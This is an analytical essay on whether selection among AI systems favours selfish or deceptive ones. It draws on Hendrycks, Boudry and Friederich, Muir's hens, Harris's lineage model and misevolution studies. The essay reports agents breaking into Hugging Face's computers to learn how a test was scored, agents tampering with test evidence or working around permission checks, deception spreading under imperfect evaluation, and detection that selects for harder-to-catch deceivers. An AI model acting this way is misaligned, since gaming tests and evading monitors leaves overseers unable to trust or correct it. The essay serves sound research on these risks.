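Its evidence about research is more relevant but has similar limits. In one project, Claude-based agents investigated how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

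Anthropic also examined 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures suggest that newer models make better suggestions than older ones. They do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher could have done better, and another Claude model did the judging. Anthropic says that people are still much better at choosing goals, and that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

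The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that such results will lead to runaway improvement. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve parts of their problem-solving machinery, but argues that improving parts under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself. He compares this to making a living cell in the laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to keep each other going.

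His comparison fits the present evidence well, since every system that has produced a capable AI model still depends on people for its goals, its tests or its computers. It is less useful for judging how much AI systems could change while people remain involved. A lineage can change a great deal without sustaining itself, as when pigeon breeders produced fantails and tumblers from the rock dove by choosing which birds to mate.

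## Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. We might instead expect systems that suit us if people decide which ones to copy and build on, just as pigeon breeders got fantails because they wanted them.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad motive. A male lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him sooner is selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, applies the term even to an AI system that helps people build more intelligent successors, if those successors are harder to understand.

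### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ from each other, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between states will increasingly determine which systems spread, whatever their designers intend.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. The exceptions mostly involve relatives or partners who return favours, and neither is likely to protect people from systems more capable than they are.
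4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and people could lose control of them.

For premise 1, Hendrycks counts reusing an earlier system's design or data as enough heredity, even if developers train the new system from scratch. He also expects AI systems to evolve quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in one human lifetime.

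The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose one company tells its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they may earn more, and other companies may copy them. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so embedded in a firm's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off. The embedded system will probably stay in use longer, even if nobody designed it to.

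Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's systems learn for themselves and acquire abilities that their developers did not foresee. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems spread at people's expense. Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable, since enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competition that drives it.

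### Natural selection by degrees

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept premise 1 but think Hendrycks then changes the meaning of "natural selection". In premise 1, the term covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including breeding. In premise 3, it has to mean blind selection, where nobody chooses, because breeding can favour the opposite of selfishness. People have often killed dogs that attacked them, or stopped those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich therefore reject premise 2 if it means that competition will make selection blind.

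They describe the difference using an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who asks how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of natural selection rather than whether it undergoes natural selection. It can differ from them, for example, in how accurately its members copy themselves or in how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than on luck. Each of these is a dimension of what he calls a Darwinian space, and every population has a place in it. Wild rabbits are close to the clearest cases. A computer virus that spreads without ever changing is further away, and so is an empire that grows but has no offspring.

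The table compares rabbits with AI systems on the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich emphasise.

| Dimension | Wild rabbits | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that designers make for a purpose |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Selection | Predators, disease and food supply | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
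| Control of reproduction | The rabbits mate without supervision | Companies decide which systems to build and release |

Human control of reproduction is the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet the test, because developers decide which models get made. OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it, rather than GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed with other models. Developers also try to select for usefulness and obedience, and to remove signs of deceit or a drive for power.

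Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons while keeping full control over which ones it copies. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, goes further and rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems, because we have a kind of responsibility for what we build that we do not have for evolution. That is a good reason not to blame evolution for a company's decisions, but we cannot infer from it which systems those decisions will favour.

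### Do breeders have a free choice?

Hendrycks's strongest reply is that selection also acts on developers. A company that insists on docile systems may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not always made technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and a serious failure can ruin an airline. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to lower standards.

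These examples show that competition and safety can go together, but the conditions favoured safety. Airline passengers risk their own lives, and crashes are widely reported. An AI company's customer might profit from an agent that deceives somebody else, and the victim might never find out. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. General-purpose AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, and its developers understand much less about how it works. They conclude that AI will be harder to regulate, but see no reason why this should favour selfishness in particular.

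### Hens that killed each other

Poultry breeding is a test of the domestication analogy, because breeders got aggression they did not want. Egg producers had long selected hens for how many eggs each one laid. But they kept the hens several to a cage, where they pecked each other, often fatally, unless workers trimmed their beaks.

In an experiment published in 1996, the American geneticist William Muir selected whole groups instead. He housed each family of hens together in a cage, left their beaks intact, and kept or rejected families according to how the group performed. Between the second and fourth generations, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% to about 9%, roughly the same as for unselected hens living alone. The average number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237, mainly because the hens lived about twice as long.

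Picking the best individuals can produce worse groups. Suppose nine peaceful hens share a cage and each lays 200 eggs a year. If one of the nine is instead a bully who takes more than her share of the food, she lays 20 more eggs and each of the other eight lays 10 fewer. She lays 220 and they lay 190 each, so a breeder who picks the best layer will pick the bully. If all nine hens are bullies, each gains 20 eggs but loses 80, and lays only 140. A breeder who compares whole cages will keep the peaceful one.

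Muir's 1996 experiment compared his selected families with unselected hens. The evidence about individual selection came from related trials with a commercial strain, which suffered far more deaths in shared cages than Muir's line did. The two strains also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual selection. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that Muir himself bred a line of violent hens by choosing the best layer from each cage.

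Even so, it is good evidence against relying on domestication alone. The breeders of the commercial strain controlled all its reproduction and selected a trait they wanted, yet the hens killed each other. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI agent finishes the most tasks might favour one that takes computing time from the others. But it also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the selection criteria, because Muir largely solved the problem in a few generations by changing what he selected. This could be harder with AI systems because, unlike hens, they might work out how they are being scored.

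### Whole systems or their parts?

The engineer Eric Drexler questions premise 1's assumption that selection acts on whole AI systems. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes his view that in AI development "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on systems that have to survive. Training keeps the changes to a model's parameters (its weights) that improve its score, and developers keep the designs and methods that work. A single product may also combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual for an instinct of self-preservation to protect.

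Drexler's point is a good reason not to assume that every chatbot strives to survive as an animal does. But selection on parts can still shape how the whole behaves. Genes outlast the bodies that carry them, yet animals flee from predators because a gene's chance of being copied depends on what its body does. Similarly, if systems that resist replacement stay in use longer, developers may reuse more of their weights and methods. At present, whether developers keep using a design depends mainly on how well its products score and sell. That can favour systems that only seem useful, as Hendrycks warns, but it doesn't necessarily favour ones that try to survive.

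### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which people use it can undergo Darwinian evolution.

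Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The parasites in Ray's Tierra are an example, though he kept them inside a simulated computer.

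They therefore accept premise 3 for ecosystem scenarios, but unlike Hendrycks they do not claim that AI is already in one. They argue only that it is getting closer, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of the machine's coding agents have offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, although one agent did learn to tamper with the evidence the test relied on.

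Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk and the size of maize stalks, which have little to do with how easy an organism is to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. They show that a system can become more capable without developing a tendency to escape. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they are a poor guide to systems that can also write code and use the internet. An agent that is good at finding security flaws could protect its owner's computers or get round its owner's restrictions. Greater ability need not create a conflict between the agent and its owner, but it makes any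 conflict more dangerous.

### Many selectors

Boudry also reports an objection from Müller and colleagues that domestication assumes central control. With open-weight models, users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may train a model to be docile, but later versions may spread because they hold people's attention or get past content filters.

Boudry answers that domestication has never required central control. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, which made the breeds more varied, so having many selectors might also make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, Boudry blames that person's intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

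This works for changes that somebody intends. But suppose a million people each keep whichever free assistant they find hardest to give up. The assistants that spread will be hard to give up, although none of those users wanted that result. Darwin called a similar process in animals unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich describe it as intermediate between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Many AI systems may be selected in this way.

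### Deception without a motive

Boudry doubts that language models really deceive anyone. They learn from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI might say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. A moth with misleading wing markings is different, because the genes for those markings spread when the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

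*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues in response that deception is dangerous wherever it comes from. An agent that can both deceive people and act in the world has leverage over them, which it might use to gain more abilities. These might include making varied copies of itself, which would make an ecosystem scenario possible. This could happen, but getting from a misleading answer to a population of evolving programs would take several uncertain steps.

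Boudry's claim may hold after a model is deployed, but deception can matter earlier, during training. If the people who rate a model's answers mistake a confident falsehood for the truth, training strengthens whatever produced the falsehood. This can happen without any motive to deceive, just as the digital organisms that copied themselves slowly only during Ofria's test had no such motive.

That case also weakens the argument in *The Selfish Machine?* that it is circular to explain selfishness by deception. Boudry and Friederich reason that an AI system that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish. This is true of a system that deceives deliberately, but a faulty test can favour deceptive behaviour in a system with no aims at all.

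Boudry would want to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations before calling the case truly Darwinian, and nobody has shown this among commercial models. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, and that newer models do better on tests of whether they behave as intended. The test results are encouraging if models behave the same way outside the tests.

### Judging by behaviour

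Breeders choose animals by what they can observe, such as size and temperament. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems the same way, and will therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. If people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

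Boudry accepts that judging AI systems by their behaviour carries some risk, but points out that people bred dogs successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, for example by producing poisonous potatoes. Such mistakes usually affected one variety in a few places, whereas a company can release a flawed model to millions of users in a day. The comparison with dogs is therefore weakest for the failures that most worry Müller and colleagues.

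The two sides also disagree about how much precaution the uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, which includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that avoiding new technology also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

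The two sides agree more about AI systems that reproduce without supervision, which Boudry calls going feral. Both would ban the release of self-replicating agents, and both accept that incomplete attempts to remove them would favour the ones that are hardest to remove. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out too, so the comparison is reassuring only while AI systems still need people to run power stations and make chips.

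### Rivals or parts of one individual?

Müller and colleagues warn that evolvable AI could mark a new major transition in evolution. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry says that AI might replace people or at least dominate them. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider whether people and AI might instead become a single individual as they come to depend on each other more, with selection acting on the combination.

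In the narrower sense, a major transition joins formerly independent replicators into a whole, as happened with the mitochondrion and its host. Only an individual that combined people and AI would qualify. Self-replicating AI that displaced people would instead be a new way of passing on information.

The human and AI parts of a combined individual would share an interest only if they reproduced together. In the earlier article *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey suggests that this could happen if the AI on parents' devices were copied to their children's devices. An assistant that harmed its family would then tend to leave fewer copies, much as a mitochondrion that harms its host does. At present, AI systems spread more like influenza, from one source to millions of unrelated people, and developers replace them many times within a human generation.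 An assistant can therefore spread widely whether or not its users have children.

Even a successful merger might not be good for people. Mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, but they can no longer live on their own. Shared reproduction would limit conflict between the partners without ensuring that people kept their independence.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Agents did things that nobody had authorised in other cases that summer.

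These incidents count against the idea that AI systems will do as they are told unless natural selection has given them drives of their own. Boudry writes that a language model will sit idle for ever if nobody asks it anything. But people do give agents tasks, and an agent can do a lot of harm while pursuing one. The agents in the break-in resemble the evolved programs that found faulty ways to score well, except that the agents could act on other people's computers.

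The incidents do not show that selection has begun to favour selfish AI. OpenAI had trained the agents to complete tasks, and they did not descend from a long line of agents that had spread by breaking into computers. Müller and colleagues similarly cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or by exploiting security flaws in other machines, but call this "not yet a consequence of evolution".

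Whether selection favours such behaviour depends on what happens to the agents afterwards. If developers retrain or withdraw every agent that exceeds its instructions, selection works against the behaviour, at least where they detect it. If customers prefer those agents because they finish more tasks, and developers build the next generation from them, Hendrycks's argument begins to apply even though people still control every copy.

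## What can be predicted about systems that copy or redesign themselves?

Biologists' formulas work best when offspring closely resemble their parents, but an AI system that designs its own successor could propose a program that has almost nothing in common with itself. Harris therefore built a model in which AI systems propose their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. The model cannot forecast particular designs, but it shows which assumptions we would need to expect such systems to improve, or to deceive us.

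### A tree of programs

In standard models of mutation, a lineage can return to an earlier genotype because one mutation can reverse another, and the population eventually settles into a stable mixture. Harris assumes instead that a line of programs never returns to an earlier design. The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so repeats are very unlikely. The possible programs form a tree, with the first program at the root and its possible successors as branches.

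Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each possible successor. Harris treats these probabilities as a mechanical property of the software, not as a sign of intention. People control only fitness, which here means how much computing power they give a program's successors.

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how well its line will do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. If we start with one copy of each, B's line is larger from the third generation onwards.

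| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Harris measures long-term success by the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of a program's line after s generations, the lineage exponent is the number that

Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. It is the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation in the long run. After ten generations this factor is about 1.12 for A and 1.87 for B, and the two exponents are 1 and 2. Some lines have no exponent, because they alternate between fast and slow growth over longer and longer periods.

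A program's descendants never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its line includes theirs. If every line has an exponent, the lines with a lower exponent than the root's eventually make up a negligible share of the population.

Someone who keeps only the program with the best current score would choose A and lose B's descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to avoid this mistake by scoring coding agents partly on their descendants. But the exponent describes an endless future, so developers can only estimate it from the few generations they have seen.

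### When does fitness rise?

Fitness does not always rise in this model. If every program proposes a single successor with half its own fitness, mean fitness falls towards zero. People cannot prevent this by allocating computing power wisely, because they can choose only among the programs that have been proposed. In the Price equation, the loss in the transmission term would exceed any gain from selection.

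Harris shows that fitness rises under a condition he calls η-locking, which requires every program to have a minimum probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies, so a good design survives even if all its other successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches the highest value any line can reach.

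Suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 10 and that a tenth of each unlocked program's successors are locked copies, which no longer design anything new. The unlocked programs then multiply by at most 9 per generation. A locked line with fitness 9.8 will eventually outnumber them and make up almost the whole population, much as exact copiers took over some of Hintze's populations.

Locking guarantees less when fitness has no upper limit. A new design can be so successful that its successors outnumber all the older locked copies. If most of those successors are useless, programs with little or no fitness can repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population in this example, even while mean fitness keeps reaching new highs.

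Developers could imitate locking by reserving some computing power for exact copies of earlier systems. But the model also requires a copy's fitness never to change. A chatbot that wins customers this year may win none next year if a competitor releases a better one. High average fitness also doesn't rule out one bad program causing a catastrophe, and Harris points out that even a small chance of such a program can outweigh the benefits of all the others.

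### Why deception can spread

In this model, whatever increases fitness spreads, whether or not it is useful to people. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes the two parts evolve independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values.

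For example, suppose ability can add up to 6 to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. An honest program with the greatest ability has a fitness of 6, while an equally able deceiver has a fitness of 9. Locking preserves both ability and deception. If equal numbers of each program produce only exact copies, there will be about 58 deceivers for every honest program after ten generations.

The result depends on the assumption that deception always adds to fitness. If evaluators catch some deceivers and give them no computing power, the deceivers' average fitness falls. In this example, deception is no longer an advantage once evaluators catch more than a third of the deceivers.

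Harris suggests choosing which programs reproduce based on how well they do a well-defined computing task, instead of on human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by impressing people, which would remove one reason for deception to spread. He accepts that programs could still score well in unwanted ways by exploiting faults in the task, as the digital organisms in Ofria's experiment did when they behaved differently during a test.

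The model also leaves out much of how people develop AI. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what people do. They also cannot combine code from several earlier systems, as real developers do all the time. The model is therefore better for finding hidden assumptions than for forecasting.

### What happens to traits that nobody scores

An objective test can still leave out something important. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied this problem in self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools, working procedures or model weights as they gain experience. They call it "misevolution" when these changes cause unintended harm.

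One agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its model weights did not change. With these strategies in its memory, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a search program tried different ways of organising an agent's work and selected among them by their scores on ordinary coding tasks. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning procedure produced three answers and combined them, which looked harmless. But the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, and a complete harmful program contains more detail than a cautious answer.

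Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. A model that trained itself on coding tasks it had written became less safe over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues found that such a decline can happen even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then received a high rating after giving a refund for an unreasonable request. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

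These results are good evidence that safety can decline when nobody scores it, but only the search for a better procedure closely resembles natural selection. In the other cases, a single system changed with experience, and no variants competed to be copied. Such changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step raised the other agent's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

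*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that update themselves with otherwise identical agents that do not. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional person and had access to 89 files of emails, finances, health records and other data. The self-updating agents first worked on tasks that gave them a reason to change their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave both kinds of agent new tasks.

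The self-updating agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also broke safety rules in 316 of 720 tests. The unchanged agents broke none, largely because Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the updated agents failed and the unchanged ones passed. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the search also produced these tasks, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

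The harmful updates often began as sensible shortcuts. One agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, rather than by default. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor worked less well when the fault was in a tool, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

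*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that small losses can add up over generations. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's compliance with safety rules, about 60% remains after 50 generations, although each loss is too small for a routine check to detect. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and assume that nobody compares a late generation with the first and restores the lost compliance.

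The same work gives a general reason to expect losses: "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". That is plausible where safety checks take time or prevent an agent from finishing a task. But the combining step in Shao and colleagues' experiment made the agent less safe because it favored detail, not because it saved anything. A trait that nobody scores can also decay by chance, or survive because it helps with something people do score.

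Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain that a single failure becomes an evolutionary problem when it is retained and passed on to later systems. For example, two coding agents might both find a way around a permission check, but only one stores it as a skill, gets a high score and uses it again. A new model then learns the workaround from records of that agent's work. Gong and colleagues propose checking for such violations before accepting an update. They also warn that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the descendants may have made the same mistake separately under the same conditions.

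### Why incomplete removal selects for resistance

Finding and removing harmful variants can also be a form of selection. If a method removes most of them but misses some, the survivors will tend to be those it cannot detect or destroy. If they can reproduce and pass on what protected them, the next generation will be harder to remove.

Suppose 10 programs in a population of 1,000,000 resist a removal method that destroys 99.9% of the others. The survivors then multiply at equal rates until there are 1,000,000 programs again, and we repeat the removal.

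| Stage | Resistant | Others | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first removal | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After regrowth | 9,901 | 990,099 | 1% |
| After the second removal | 9,901 | 990 | 91% |

The first round looks very successful because only about 1,000 programs remain. After another regrowth, however, a third round would remove only about 9% of the population, because few ordinary programs are left. The method still destroys ordinary programs as effectively as before.

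Rice farmers have unintentionally done something similar to a weed called barnyard grass. Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and often has red stems, so it is easy to tell from rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a genetic study of a form that grows upright and has green stems, like the crop. The researchers estimate that this form appeared in China's Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers there weeded by hand, pulling up the plants that stood out, so the plants that looked most like rice left more seeds. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection include genes that affect the plant's shape.

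In Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), Longjiang Fan, one of the researchers, compares this unintended selection to domestication. Farmers choose crops for traits they want. Here they controlled which plants survived but favoured the trait that made the weed hardest to find, the opposite of what they were trying to achieve.

Which defence spreads among weeds depends on how farmers remove them. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the rice-like form of barnyard grass has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, suspects this is because farmers there use machines instead of weeding by hand. Looking like rice doesn't protect a weed from a herbicide that kills weeds but spares the crop, and *Genomic insights into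 the evolution of Echinochloa species* reports that barnyard grasses have evolved several mutations that make them resistant to herbicides. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* leaves open whether herbicides are now causing barnyard grass to lose its resemblance to rice.

The same could happen with AI systems if developers repeatedly removed the ones they caught deceiving people and built new versions from the rest. Catching more than a third of the deceivers would make deception disadvantageous on average in the example based on Harris's model, but it would also favour deceivers that were harder to catch. Nobody has shown this happening over many generations of commercial models.

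Using several methods at once makes resistance less likely. If 10 programs in a million resist one method, and 10 in a million resist a second for unrelated reasons, we would expect one in 10 billion to resist both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for this reason. The calculation fails if one trait defeats both methods, as the ability to recognise testing might.

Those who are less worried reply that arms races seldom end in total victory. Barnyard grass remains one of the world's worst weeds after centuries of weeding, yet farmers still harvest rice. Resistance can have drawbacks, and the losing side can change its methods. This is a good reply to the claim that resistant AI systems must eventually win. But farmers can tolerate losing part of a harvest every year, whereas a stalemate would be much less acceptable if one undetected AI system could do irreversible harm.

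### Would self-sufficient machines drift away from human needs?

A much stronger claim is that no method of control can work for ever. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen call their argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material that a system is made of. It concerns machines that could maintain and replace all their own parts without people. The argument does not require the machines to want power or resources. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, sets it out roughly as follows:

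1. Parts wear out, so self-sufficient machines would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new ones.
2. The parts and programs would vary. Those whose effects helped to maintain or produce more of the same kind would become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Computer hardware, for example, can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body.
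4. Control systems could not detect and correct every effect on the environment, so harmful effects that escaped detection would build up.
5. The machines would therefore gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

Ellen adds that error correction would favour variants whose effects it cannot detect, just as hand weeding favoured weeds that looked like rice. He reports Landry's estimate that the whole process would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary of the theory, concludes that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem cannot, even in principle, be compatible with biological life, and that the only safe choice is not to build one.

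A commenter on Ellen's post replied that an AI system could prevent such changes by copying itself exactly. Many copies could keep comparing their software using checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file, and switch off any copy that differed. With a code of 256 binary digits, the chance that a random error leaves the code unchanged is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The commenter also argued that planning changes the world much faster than selection does, so a capable system could notice a harmful drift and correct it.

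Ellen answered that methods for correcting simple errors, such as one wrong binary digit, do not extend to more ambiguous problems, such as false output from a neural network or harmful interactions between automated factories. He also argued that selection acts on every physical effect an organism has, whereas designers consider only some of them. People invented the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera cannot heal itself.

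Ellen is right that copying software exactly does not guarantee harmless behaviour, since a perfectly copied program can still run a factory that poisons a river. But that harm does not require evolution, and selection will make it worse only if machines pass on the differences that cause it. If a factory builds every replacement part from the same stored design, for example, wear in one part is not passed on to the next.

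The impossibility claim is the weakest part of the argument. Imperfect control does not have to fail completely. Human bodies control their cells imperfectly and often develop cancer, but most people live for decades before it kills them, if it ever does. To show that every possible control system must eventually fail, Landry and Ellen would need to show that uncorrected effects build up faster than any system could respond. Ellen gives reasons machines might evolve quickly, such as short production times and ready-made software, but these do not establish a limit of 500 years.

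### Does stopping selection require global coordination?

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, argues that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, human minds run as software and compete for work. Those that hand over more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs do better, until no conscious minds are left.

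Bostrom argues that under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed what makes intelligent beings successful. For example, taxes and laws could make it unprofitable to give up consciousness. The policy would have to be worldwide because groups that ignored it could outgrow the others. Suppose 99% of a population accepts limits and grows by 1% a year, while the remaining 1% rejects them and grows by 3%. The two groups would be equal in size after about 234 years, so partial coordination in this example only delays the outcome.

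The conclusion depends on Bostrom's conditions. Selection threatens a trait we value only if the trait is a disadvantage in competition and offspring inherit the alternative. Curiosity or honesty might survive because they are useful. A majority that accepted limits could also use its greater resources to restrain the minority that did not, if it acted early enough.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order that can solve global coordination problems. A world government is only one possible kind. He also regards a stable and repressive world regime as a serious danger. A singleton powerful enough to stop all unwanted selection could also stop people from correcting its mistakes.

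### Designs that limit evolution

Less drastic remedies try to remove or redirect one of the ingredients of evolution.

| Remedy | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Prevents new inherited variants | All the copies share the same faults, and their memories and tools may still change |
| Human control of reproduction | Prevents systems from multiplying without approval | People may approve a harmful system or fail to notice an unauthorised copy |
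| Objective selection criteria | Remove the advantage of impressing human judges | Systems may exploit the test, and traits that it ignores may decay |

Exact copying is the only one of these that can stop adaptation completely. If every copy of an escaped program is identical and cannot change, a removal method that works on one should work on all. But a fault that disables one copy or makes it dangerous may also affect all the others. Exact copying also has to cover more than the model's weights. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests kept the same weights throughout, and only its memory changed.

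When people control reproduction, systems can improve because people can test new variants before copying them. In this breeder scenario, the result depends on what people select. Objective criteria can make that choice more reliable, but they do not limit reproduction, and Shao and colleagues' search shows that selecting only by an objective coding score can favour a less safe agent. The criteria would need to include safety as well as ability.

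A company could combine these remedies by releasing only exact copies, erasing their memories after each task, and developing new versions in a closed laboratory where people approve every successor. Evolution would then happen only in the laboratory, as long as nothing escaped. But agents without lasting memories may be less useful. In Das and colleagues' tests, the self-updating agents completed more tasks than the unchanged ones. A company that erased its agents' memories could therefore lose customers to one that did not, a small version of Bostrom's coordination problem.
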